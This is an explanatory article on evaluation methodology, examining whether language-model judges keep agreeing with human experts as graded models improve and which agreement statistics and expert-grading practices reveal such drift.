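# Checking whether language-model judges still agree with human experts as the graded models improve

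## What a judge is checked against, and how the agreement can be lost

A language-model judge, or judge, is a language model that researchers prompt to score, rank, or pass and fail the outputs of other models, called the graded models. Researchers use judges for work such as advice, summaries, essays and long pieces of professional reasoning, where no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Qualified people can grade this work, but they are slow and expensive. Experts therefore usually grade only a sample, and their grades are called the expert reference. Someone confirms that the judge's grades are close to the expert reference, and the judge then grades the rest alone. This works only if the judge keeps agreeing with experts as the graded models get stronger.

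### Judge formats

In the pairwise format, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked two models to explain, with three examples, how bond purchases by the US Federal Reserve affect daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, mostly repeated that the money supply goes up. Vicuna-13B, the same model with extra training on conversations, described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as the judge, picked Vicuna's answer. The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of models, from 15 pairs for six models to 190 for twenty.

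A judge can also score one answer at a time. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a template for rating a news summary from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on four dimensions, so a summary might get 5 for fluency and 2 for relevance. This takes less computation, but Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss subtle differences between answers and are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes.

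The third format is the rubric, a list of criteria for each task. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of high-stakes professional reasoning, the judge marks whether the answer meets each criterion. As an invented example, a rubric for a question about contesting a tax bill might require the answer to give the appeal deadline. The judge then has to find a deadline and check it, which is a narrower task than deciding how good the answer is.

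### One check, then years of use

*PRBench* checked its judge before using it. Three candidate judges and two experts graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts at 0.603 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance so that 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.589. *PRBench* chose o4-mini, which was about as good as the best candidate and cheaper to run. This is a respectable check, because it used real experts and compared the judge's agreement with theirs. But it covers two models on one occasion, so anyone who later tests a stronger model on the benchmark is assuming that the 0.603 still holds.

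The habit goes back largely to a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers to the 80 two-turn questions in the MT-Bench set from six models, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 as judge agreed with these people 85% of the time, and they agreed with one another 81% of the time. These results are the source of the widely repeated claim of "over 80%" agreement with human preferences.

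Both figures leave out ties, including comparisons in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, which the team counted as ties. On the first turn of the conversations, 859 of 1,343 votes remained after these exclusions. With the excluded votes included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans. The well-known figure therefore describes the clearer two thirds of the comparisons, among models that are weak by today's standards. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for an AI dental-hygiene coach, still cites it as background, alongside a list of known limits.

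Many teams don't check their judge against human grades even once. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation. Under 1% of papers used a judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, more than used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 explicitly compared it with human grades.

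### What the first figure is worth

There are reasons to distrust the initial agreement from which any loss is measured. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note that researchers mostly defend judges by showing that their scores correlate with human grades. This defense requires sound human grades, but surveys of human evaluation have found vague instructions, missing definitions and little agreement on who counts as qualified. Judge studies also use procedures that differ from those the human graders followed. In SummEval, a popular set of human-graded summaries, annotators looked at five summaries together and rated them from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues found judge studies that had the model rate each summary alone, or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and one that gave the judge no definition of fluency. A correlation between two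 procedures that differ this much is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low.

High agreement with humans on one task does not guarantee high agreement on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets, together called JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on one instruction-following set and 0.01 on a medical-safety set, with an average of 0.28 across the datasets with categorical labels. Some of the worst results partly reflect refusals, since the team replaced invalid responses with random labels. Where humans had given graded scores, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. All the models also matched human judgment better on text written by people than on text generated by machines. Both gaps give reason for caution about using a judge in place of experts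 to grade model output, although the team calls its explanation of the expert gap speculative.

### Three changes that can break the agreement

An agreement figure compares a judge with experts on a set of outputs. The judge, the experts, and the outputs can each change while the other two stay the same.

Agreement can fall when the answers come from newer models, even if the judge model, its prompt and the experts' standard stay the same. This is a loss of tracking. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call it "judge drift" and stress that the judge itself need not change.

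Other researchers use "judge drift" to mean something else. In Li's *Who Drifted* (2026), it means that a provider has silently updated the model behind the judge, or a team has edited the scoring prompt, so the same outputs now get different scores. A clearer name for this is a judge version change. Such a change can greatly alter the judge's verdicts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares versions of the same model families as reviewers of the same research papers. Under one prompt, the older Claude Opus accepted 95% of the papers and the newer one accepted 21%. Rewording the prompt or changing the software around the model never brought the gap below 43 percentage points.

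A newer or larger judge is not reliably better either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines five version updates in essay scoring. Severity shifted in all five, and agreement clearly changed in four, rising in some and falling in others. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested successively larger Qwen3 judges, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and found a robust gain only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion.

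It is useful to name the two kinds of "drift" separately because they need different tests. To detect a change in the judge, Li has it periodically re-score an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs with stored human grades. New graded models cannot affect those outputs, so if the scores on them shift by more than chance, the judge has changed. For the same reason, the anchor set cannot reveal a loss of tracking, since a judge can score old outputs exactly as before and still grade the newest models' outputs badly. Detecting that requires a fresh sample of outputs from the newest models, graded by both experts and the judge.

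Experts can also change their standards. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found that researchers evaluating dialogue systems now ask human graders about fluency and informativeness far less than they used to, probably because modern models are nearly always fluent. Researchers evaluating summaries now ask more about factual accuracy and missing content. These findings cover the questions graders are asked, so they do not show whether experts grade the same answer more strictly from one year to the next. But experts who read excellent answers all day probably become harder to impress than they were in 2023. If standards do rise, agreement falls without any fault in the judge or the outputs, and the stored grades in an anchor set slowly go out of date.

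### Why stronger models might defeat an unchanged judge

Four mechanisms could make a judge agree less with human experts as the graded models improve. All four are hypotheses to test, because the early hints for them come from Zheng and colleagues, whose graded models were far weaker than today's.

As models improve, their errors may become subtler, because crude mistakes disappear first and leave errors such as a wrong step in a fluent proof. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade answers to ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. In one example, it could solve the elementary problem on its own but still made a mistake after seeing the answers. Failures fell to 6 when GPT-4 was told to work out a solution before grading, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution it had produced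 independently. Current judges are much better at maths, so these rates mean little now. But the trials also showed that a plausible answer can lead a judge into error, and answers from a more persuasive model would be more likely to do so. If this is happening, we would expect judges to pass a growing share of the outputs that experts reject.

As models improve, the differences between their outputs may also shrink. When two answers are both good, a coarse scale gives them the same score, and a judge's small bias towards length or position can decide which one it prefers. On MT-Bench, agreement between judges and humans was lower for closely matched models. If this is the cause, agreement should fall when two strong models of similar quality are compared, but not when a new model is compared with an old, weak one.

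A judge may also be unable to verify a correct answer because the graded model can solve problems that the judge cannot. Zheng and colleagues attribute some grading failures to judges lacking the right answer. The expected error is that the judge rejects good work, mostly on the hardest questions. Giving the judge an expert's solution should remove much of this error, which makes this the easiest of the four causes to test.

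Finally, developers may tune their systems towards what judges reward, either on purpose or by picking whichever version scores best. In the 2023 experiments, training LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised the MT-Bench score GPT-4 gave it from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues interpreted this as the model learning a style that GPT-4 prefers, and added that people may well prefer it too. Such tuning breaks the agreement only where it raises the judge's scores but not the experts' grades.

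A judge inflates a strong model's score when it passes subtle errors and deflates it when it rejects answers it cannot verify. These effects can offset each other, so the average score can look accurate even as more individual verdicts are wrong. Some parts of judging may also get easier if stronger models explain their reasoning more clearly.

### What it means to stop tracking

People use judges to decide whether a particular output is acceptable, which of several models is best, and how much better this generation of models is than the last. A judge can be right about one of these questions and wrong about another. The invented figures below, for 100 answers from each of two models, show how.

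| Experts accept (older, newer) | Judge accepts (older, newer) | Verdicts that match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80 | 60, 80 | 160 of 200 | Order and gain correct, one verdict in five wrong |
| 60, 80 | 60, 90 | 190 of 200 | Order correct, gain of 30 points where experts see 20 |
| 80, 83 | 80, 78 | 195 of 200 | Order reversed |

In the first row, the judge makes ten mistakes in each direction on each model, and they cancel. In the third row, it wrongly rejects five answers, all from the newer model. Agreement on single outputs is highest in the case where the ranking is wrong, because a ranking depends on whether the errors fall more heavily on one model and on how close the models are.

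Published results show similar splits. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three judges ranked the experimental settings alike, but each correlated only weakly with the human consensus on individual cases (0.16 to 0.33). The human reference may partly explain the weak correlation, since the three annotators hardly agreed on exact scores for comprehensiveness. Results also depend on the choice of test. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges passed a threshold for correlation with human scores, but only 27 reached the top tier once the researchers also applied Cohen's kappa.

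The size of a gain is the most fragile of the three conclusions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version gave scores about a third of a standard deviation higher than the old one. A team that graded last year's model with the old version and this year's with the new one would report that difference as progress. The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores could hardly be used to rank them, though it still wrote comments specific to each proposal.

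Even when the judge version stays the same, the judge can run out of room at the top of its scale. In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own MT-Bench answers an average score of 8.99 out of 10, which left about one point to separate all better models.

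## Choosing measures that reveal a loss of agreement

To check whether a judge still tracks the experts, a team compares a measure of agreement from one re-grading round (when experts and the judge grade the same sample) with the same measure from an earlier round. This comparison can mislead, because most of the usual measures change when the graded models improve, even if the judge's error rates stay the same, and some hardly change when the judge gets much worse.

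### Pass and fail verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. Two graders who each passed nine answers in ten at random, without reading any of them, would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two possible verdicts, chance agreement is the expert's pass rate times the judge's pass rate, plus the expert's fail rate times the judge's fail rate. Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score considerably. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, includes a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

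Neither figure shows which way the judge errs, so we also need sensitivity, the share of expert-accepted outputs that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of expert-rejected outputs that it fails. All of these measures compare the judge with the experts on individual outputs, while the signed error compares them over a whole set. It is the judge's pass rate minus the experts' pass rate, so a positive value means the judge is too lenient overall.

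In an invented example, a judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 80% of wrong ones. The base rate (the share of answers that experts consider correct) rises from 50% for the older model to 90% for the newer one.

| Case | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Raw agreement | Kappa | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.70 | +5 points |
| Newer model, judge as before | 90% | 90% | 80% | 89% | 0.53 | −7 points |
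| Newer model, judge misses more errors | 90% | 90% | 50% | 86% | 0.34 | −4 points |

If the judge's error rates stay the same, raw agreement rises by four points but kappa drops by 0.17. Kappa drops because both graders now pass most answers, which raises chance agreement from 50% to 76%, and the judge's mistakes then make up a larger share of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. A team that tracked only kappa would wrongly conclude that the judge had become less accurate.

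A team that watched only raw agreement would miss that the judge had gotten worse. When the judge passes half of all wrong answers, raw agreement is still 86%, a point higher than for the older model. The signed error also appears to improve, shrinking from −7 to −4 points, because the extra wrong answers that the judge passes offset some of the correct answers that it fails.

Real data can closely resemble the bottom row. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Experts labeled the feedback from six of the models and rejected about 7.5% of it. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts on 91% of items, with a kappa of 0.24. A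 rule that passed everything would agree on 92.5%.

Of the 14 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, and passed the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. Its raw agreement comes to about 82%, so anyone who chose a judge by raw agreement would have rejected the one that found the most errors. The judges date from 2023 to 2025 and worked on one task, and current judges may do better. But whenever experts accept most outputs, as they do with better models, raw agreement depends mainly on how often a judge passes the valid ones.

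### Separating the judge's errors from the base rate

The judge's pass rate follows from the base rate and the judge's two error rates:

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

This explains why the signed error changed from +5 to −7 in the example. As models improve, the judge sees fewer wrong answers that it could pass by mistake and more correct answers that it could fail by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones. This judge overestimates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it when the true accuracy is higher. For the judge in the table, that threshold is two thirds. A judge can therefore appear to turn from lenient to harsh over several generations of models while its error rates stay the same.

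The formula also shows what happens to the gap between two models. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive the relation:

measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. With J at 0.70, the true gain of 40 points in the example appears as a gain of 28. If specificity falls to 50%, J falls to 0.40, and a real difference of 5 points between two new models appears as 2 points, which sampling noise can easily hide. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, gives the same information on a more familiar scale.

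Collot and colleagues use J to choose between judges. In one of their cases, experts had marked 8.3% of 1,000 responses as safety violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has higher raw agreement (90% to 85%), but A has higher J (0.61 to 0.49). Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is also higher for B (0.42 to 0.38), so correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of the base rate. In 100,000 simulated comparisons of three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking five models 75% of the time, against 68% for the judge with the highest raw agreement. The simulation drew judges' error rates at random from the whole range, so it included many judges that no one would use, and the size of the advantage may be different in real choices.

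J is useful for comparing rounds because a change in the base rate alone doesn't affect it. If J falls, something else has happened, such as a change in the judge or a new kind of error that it misses. But the formula for the measured difference assumes, as Collot and colleagues state, that the judge has the same error rates on every model it grades. That assumption fails when the judge stops tracking the experts. In the example, a judge with 80% specificity on the older model and 50% on the newer one measures a gain of 31 points. A judge that did not get worse measures 28 points, which is further from the true gain of 40.

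J also treats every expert grade as correct. Collot and colleagues consider this an advantage, and object that kappa measures consistency between two graders rather than accuracy against the truth. Their argument works only if experts make no mistakes. Suppose that experts misgrade 5% of all answers, whatever their quality. When half of the answers are correct, a perfect judge has a measured specificity of 95%. When 90% are correct, its measured specificity falls to 68%, because nearly a third of the answers that experts reject are in fact good. Errors in the expert grades can therefore produce what looks like a loss of tracking, and the effect grows as models improve. Kappa has the practical advantage that the same formula works for two experts, which gives a baseline affected by the same errors.

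Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) replaced Cohen's kappa with Scott's pi in a later revision of *Judging the Judges*, citing known theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's pi has the same formula but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two graders' pass rates. The choice hardly matters in the invented example, where both measures come to 0.53 when the base rate reaches 90% and the judge's error rates stay the same. Using the same measure in every round is more important.

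### Scores on a scale

When a judge scores answers from 1 to 5, a miss by one point is less serious than a miss by four. Weighted kappa takes this into account by giving each disagreement a penalty:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

The common quadratic form penalizes a miss by the square of the difference between the two scores, so a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports this measure for a judge that scores the structure of proposed laws. The judge scored 0.84 against the combined grades of five experts, while pairs of experts scored between 0.74 and 0.90 against each other. The judge was within one level of the experts on 98.5% of the 135 examples.

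Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together:

correlation = covariance of judge and expert scores / (standard deviation of judge scores × standard deviation of expert scores)

Correlation and quadratic weighted kappa can both be high even when every score is wrong. If experts spread their scores evenly over 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge always gives one point more, the judge never agrees with the experts, but the correlation is 1 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.71. Only the signed error, here the average of judge score minus expert score, shows the problem directly, with a value of +1. This is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the judge's offset from human scores alongside agreement.

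Correlation has a second weakness that matters more as models improve. If most of the new outputs are good, the experts' scores lie closer together, and the same amount of judge error does more damage to the correlation. Suppose that experts measure true quality exactly and that the judge's score is true quality plus a random error with a variance of 0.25. Then:

correlation = √(variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + error variance))

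If a judge's typical error is half a point, its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with true quality when true quality has a variance of 1, but only 0.71 when that variance narrows to 0.25. The judge is equally accurate in both cases. The correlation would also fall to 0.71 if the variance of true quality stayed at 1 and the judge's error variance quadrupled to 1, which would double its typical error to one point. A lower correlation could therefore mean either that the answers have become uniformly good or that the judge has become much worse, whereas the typical error rises only in the second case.

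Correlation falls more steeply when the expert grades also contain error. If they contain as much random error as the judge's, the correlation drops from 0.80 to 0.50, and two such experts would correlate with each other no better than 0.50. Weighted kappa for the judge that always adds one point also falls, from 0.71 to 0.33, if experts begin to use only the scores 3 and 4.

The intraclass correlation is a stricter alternative to Pearson's. It divides the variance between outputs by the total variance, which includes variance from graders being systematically harsher or more lenient than each other, so a constant offset lowers it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer it for this reason. But it too falls when outputs become more alike, because the variance between outputs is on top of the fraction. They also report the normalized mean absolute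 error:

normalized error = average size of (judge score − expert score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

A narrower range of quality does not in itself change this figure, so it is a useful partner for any correlation.

The same study gives a practical reason to keep the same scale between rounds. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Across all items, the models' average scores were closest to the human averages on the 0–5 scale and furthest from them on the 0–10 scale. A team that switched scales between rounds could therefore see agreement rise or fall when neither the judge nor the graded models had changed. Results also differed greatly between benchmarks, which the overall figures did not show, so pooling tasks into one coefficient is risky.

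### The order of models and the size of a gain

To check a ranking of models, it makes sense to compare the judge's whole ranking with the experts'. Kendall's tau takes every possible pair of models and checks whether the judge and the experts put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

share of swapped pairs = (1 − tau) / 2

Six models form 15 pairs. If the judge orders three of those pairs differently from the experts, tau is 0.6 and the share of swapped pairs is 20%. The share is easier to interpret because it is the chance that the judge and the experts disagree about which of two randomly picked models is better. Tau converts exactly to this share only if neither ranking contains ties.

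A judge can rank models well even when its scores are inaccurate. Thakur and colleagues compared judges with human graders on the answers of nine models to 400 trivia questions. They deliberately chose an easy setting, and their human graders matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Even so, judges with raw agreement above 90% could give a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. Mistral 7B, a small model, had much lower agreement than the best judges but ranked the nine models almost exactly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A simple program that marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer reached 0.99. Both made fairly consistent errors across models, so their rankings stayed close to the human one. However, the nine models ranged from Llama-2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and models that different are easy to rank. A judge can have a high rank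 correlation across such a wide range and still put the best few models in the wrong order.

Tau also contains no information about distances. To check whether the judge gets the size of an improvement right, we need the signed error for each model separately:

judge's gain − experts' gain = signed error on the newer model − signed error on the older model

A judge that scores every model four points too high still reports the right gain between models, because the constant offset cancels out. An offset on the newer model alone changes the reported gain by the same amount. These offsets can be large. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the 14 judges' estimates of the share of valid feedback from one model, Qwen Coder Plus, ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, while experts accepted 92.8%.

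High agreement on single outputs offers little protection against this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examines how often statistical tests on judge scores show a difference between systems when none exists. For scores on a short rating scale, the risk of this error was highest at levels of weighted kappa and intraclass correlation that researchers usually call "almost perfect". It was still high at 0.90 and returned to normal only above 0.99. This is probably because a judge with little random error produces precise averages, so a small bias towards one system looks like a statistically significant difference.

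### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The largest recent comparison of these measures is *Reliability without Validity* by Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026). In March and April 2026, they ran 21 judges, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three sets of answers with stored labels, and collected about 541,000 judgments. The sets were MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled with human preferences; JudgeBench, with 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

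Raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Mean gap between raw agreement and kappa | Smallest and largest gap | Range of kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 38.6 points | 33.8 to 41.3 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 23.7 points | 8.1 to 38.5 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 10.2 points | 5.8 to 21.3 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

On JudgeBench and RewardBench, chance agreement explains most of the gap between percent agreement and kappa. When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and the gap equals the share of items the judge gets wrong. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0% of the RewardBench labels, which would give a kappa of 0.88, and its actual kappa was 0.879.

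On MT-Bench, chance explains only part of the gap between the 85% raw agreement and the kappa of about 0.48 that Norman and colleagues report. They attribute the whole gap to chance, which would produce agreement of about one third if the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common. On that assumption, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably account for most of the remaining difference, because their raw agreement leaves out comparisons that humans called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. The original MT-Bench figures support this reading. When ties count, GPT-4 agrees with humans 66% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is 33%, as Zheng and colleagues state. So the often repeated advice that "85% agreement" is really a kappa of 0.48 combines a correction for chance with a change in which comparisons count. Anyone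 who tracks a judge over time should set the rule for ties before the first round and keep it the same.

The treatment of ties may also explain why MT-Bench hardly separates the judges. By the same rough calculation, humans agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.45 on the first turn of the conversations, which is in the middle of the judges' range, so a better judge has little room to score higher. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 have kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench.

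The ranking of the judges depends heavily on the benchmark. In the paper's table of ranks, Llama 3.3 70B is 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. Eleven of the 21 judges move by at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks. According to the paper, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stay in the top three throughout, but its table has Opus fourth on RewardBench. In that table, 67 of the 210 pairs of judges (32%) are ordered differently on MT-Bench and JudgeBench, which gives a Kendall's tau of only 0.36.

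The contrast is even sharper between studies. Mixtral 8x22B is among the three weakest judges on all of these benchmarks, but in *Judge's Verdict*, on a different set of 1,994 items, its kappa is 0.813, slightly above the average of 0.801 between human graders.

Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges repeat their own verdicts. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs. But it chose the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Running a judge several times is an easy way to measure noise, but it cannot replace a comparison with experts.

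In this study, the team turned off or restricted the judges' step-by-step reasoning where it could, so the judges might perform differently in normal use. All three benchmarks also consist of stored answers. The results show how much the choice of measure and test set matters, but they cannot show whether agreement falls as the graded models get stronger.

### What to report in every round

Four measures cover the three uses of a judge without producing a report that nobody reads.

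| Measure | What it checks | What can move it when the judge's error rates stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity, with the number of outputs behind each | Single verdicts | Mistakes in the expert grades |
| Kappa, next to kappa between experts | Single verdicts | A change in the base rate |
| Signed error for each graded model | The size of a gain | A change in the base rate |
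| Share of swapped pairs | The order of models | Models becoming closer in quality |

If the judge gives scores, weighted kappa replaces kappa, and the normalized error and the standard deviation of the expert scores replace sensitivity and specificity. Raw agreement can stay in the report because readers expect it, but it should not be the only basis for a decision.

Sample size matters most for specificity, the share of expert-rejected outputs that the judge also rejects. If experts accept 90% of a sample of 200 outputs, only 20 remain for estimating specificity, and changing the judge's verdict on four of them moves the estimate by 20 percentage points. This imprecision is a problem because specificity would fall first if the judge passed subtle errors.

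One number cannot replace all four. For pass/fail verdicts, outputs fall into four groups: those passed by both the experts and the judge, by neither, by only the experts, or by only the judge. The four shares add up to 100%, so it takes three numbers to describe them. The base rate, sensitivity and specificity are enough, and every other pass/fail measure in this section can be calculated from them, but they cannot be recovered from any single measure. For example, a kappa of 0.53 could come from the unchanged judge in the first example, with a base rate of 90%, or from a judge that has become much worse, with a base rate of 50%. Even a complete set of pass/fail figures for all models combined would not show how the errors are distributed across models, which determines whether the ranking is right.

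## Getting expert grades that can serve as the reference

Every measure of agreement uses the expert grades as the truth, or as the best available substitute for it. If the experts can't detect the errors that matter, a judge can agree with them closely and still be wrong.

### Who counts as an expert

An expert here is someone who can find the important errors in the outputs, and how much knowledge that takes depends on the task. In *Judge's Verdict*, graders compared each answer with a reference answer, so the team recruited professionals with a bachelor's degree or higher, relevant knowledge and experience grading similar systems. Most questions about managing diabetes alongside a food allergy have no reference answer, and noticing that a fluent reply is unsafe probably takes clinical training.

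A trial is a better way to choose expert graders than relying on job titles. The graders for *Judge's Verdict* studied examples and then completed a 350-task pilot. Staff checked all the pilot work and required 80% accuracy before the real grading began. A trial for grading strong models should also include otherwise good answers with one planted error, because someone who spots a weak model's obvious mistakes may still miss a wrong step in a polished argument.

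Lay raters cost less, but they may make the judge look better than it is. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 questions in their own field. Ten crowdworkers per field did the same, and GPT-4 was the judge.

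| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge and lay raters | 80% | 80% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with experts by four points and lowered its agreement with lay raters by four. The experts' written reasons explain part of the gap. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often missed such problems. It also tended to treat more detail as more clarity, whereas the experts worried about overwhelming a patient.

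The size of the gap is uncertain. All the judge's agreement figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is based on 25 questions. The gap would then be four or five questions per field, too few to support the highly significant difference that Szymanski and colleagues report. GPT-4 is also several generations old. But the direction of the gap matches the JUDGE-BENCH results for experts and non-experts. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that developers tune models mostly on lay preferences. If so, lay raters and judges miss some of the same problems, and hiring more lay raters won't reveal them.

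### From written criteria to stored grades

Before anyone grades, the team should write down what each grade means, with borderline examples. *Judge's Verdict* used three scores: 1 for an answer that fully addresses the question, 0.5 for partial coverage, and 0 for failure or a factual conflict. The judge needs the same definitions. Without them, it may grade a different quality under the same name, as GPT-4 did with clarity.

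The experts then grade some practice outputs, discuss their differences and revise the criteria, which then stay fixed for the round. Regular meetings help graders stay consistent, and the *Judge's Verdict* team held them weekly. But graders can also learn the same mistakes in these meetings, so high agreement after a lot of joint training is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

Experts shouldn't know which model wrote the output they are grading, because an expert who knows that an answer comes from the newest model may forgive an odd step or search harder for a flaw. The team removes model names and any remarks in which a model identifies itself, then shuffles the outputs. Experts also grade alone, because if they confer first, their agreement no longer shows how often two of them would independently reach the same grade.

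Adjudication comes afterwards. Where grades differ, the experts discuss the output or another expert decides, and someone records the reason. The adjudicated grade is usually the better reference for sensitivity and specificity, but it is misleading to compare the judge's agreement with that grade to the experts' agreement with each other. Suppose that three experts and a judge are each right on 90% of pass/fail grades and make their mistakes independently. Any two experts agree on 82% of outputs, and so do the judge and any one expert. But the judge agrees with the experts' majority vote on 88%. Comparing 88% with 82% would make the judge look better than the experts, although they are equally accurate.

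Teams should therefore keep every individual grade, with a code for the expert, the date, the version of the criteria and the reason given. Many public datasets lack this information. For *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) collected 20 datasets with several human grades per item. Earlier tests for comparing a model with a panel need the same people to grade every item, and 11 of the datasets did not meet those tests' requirements.

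### What happens when experts see the judge's score

Experts also shouldn't see the judge's grade before giving their own. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay. GPT-5.5 scored the transmissions from 1 to 5, and one expert re-scored 180 of them. Weighted kappa for the overall rating was 0.60, which they call substantial agreement. However, the expert's grading files showed the judge's scores next to the blank fields for the expert's own.

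Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated the agreement. They report no blind grades for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. The expert's overall ratings were on average 0.79 points higher than the judge's, so the expert did not simply copy the judge, but a blinded expert might have differed more. Only one person graded, so there is no expert-expert agreement to compare with the 0.60.

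A simple model shows how much damage is possible. If an expert copies the judge's grade on some share of outputs and grades the rest independently, and both use each grade equally often, then:

measured kappa = share copied + (1 − share copied) × true kappa

If experts can see the judge's scores and copy one in five, a true kappa of 0.50 is measured as 0.60. The risk is greater when a team compares rounds, because experts are more likely to rely on a visible score when the work is hard to check. Suppose true kappa falls from 0.60 to 0.40 as the graded models improve, while the share of copied scores rises from zero to a third. Measured kappa would stay at 0.60, and the team would miss the decline in agreement.

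### How many experts and how many outputs

Advice on how many raters to use differs because studies have different aims. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology used five real datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures to simulate human ratings of two models, one worse than the other by a known amount. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few for reproducible comparisons, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten.

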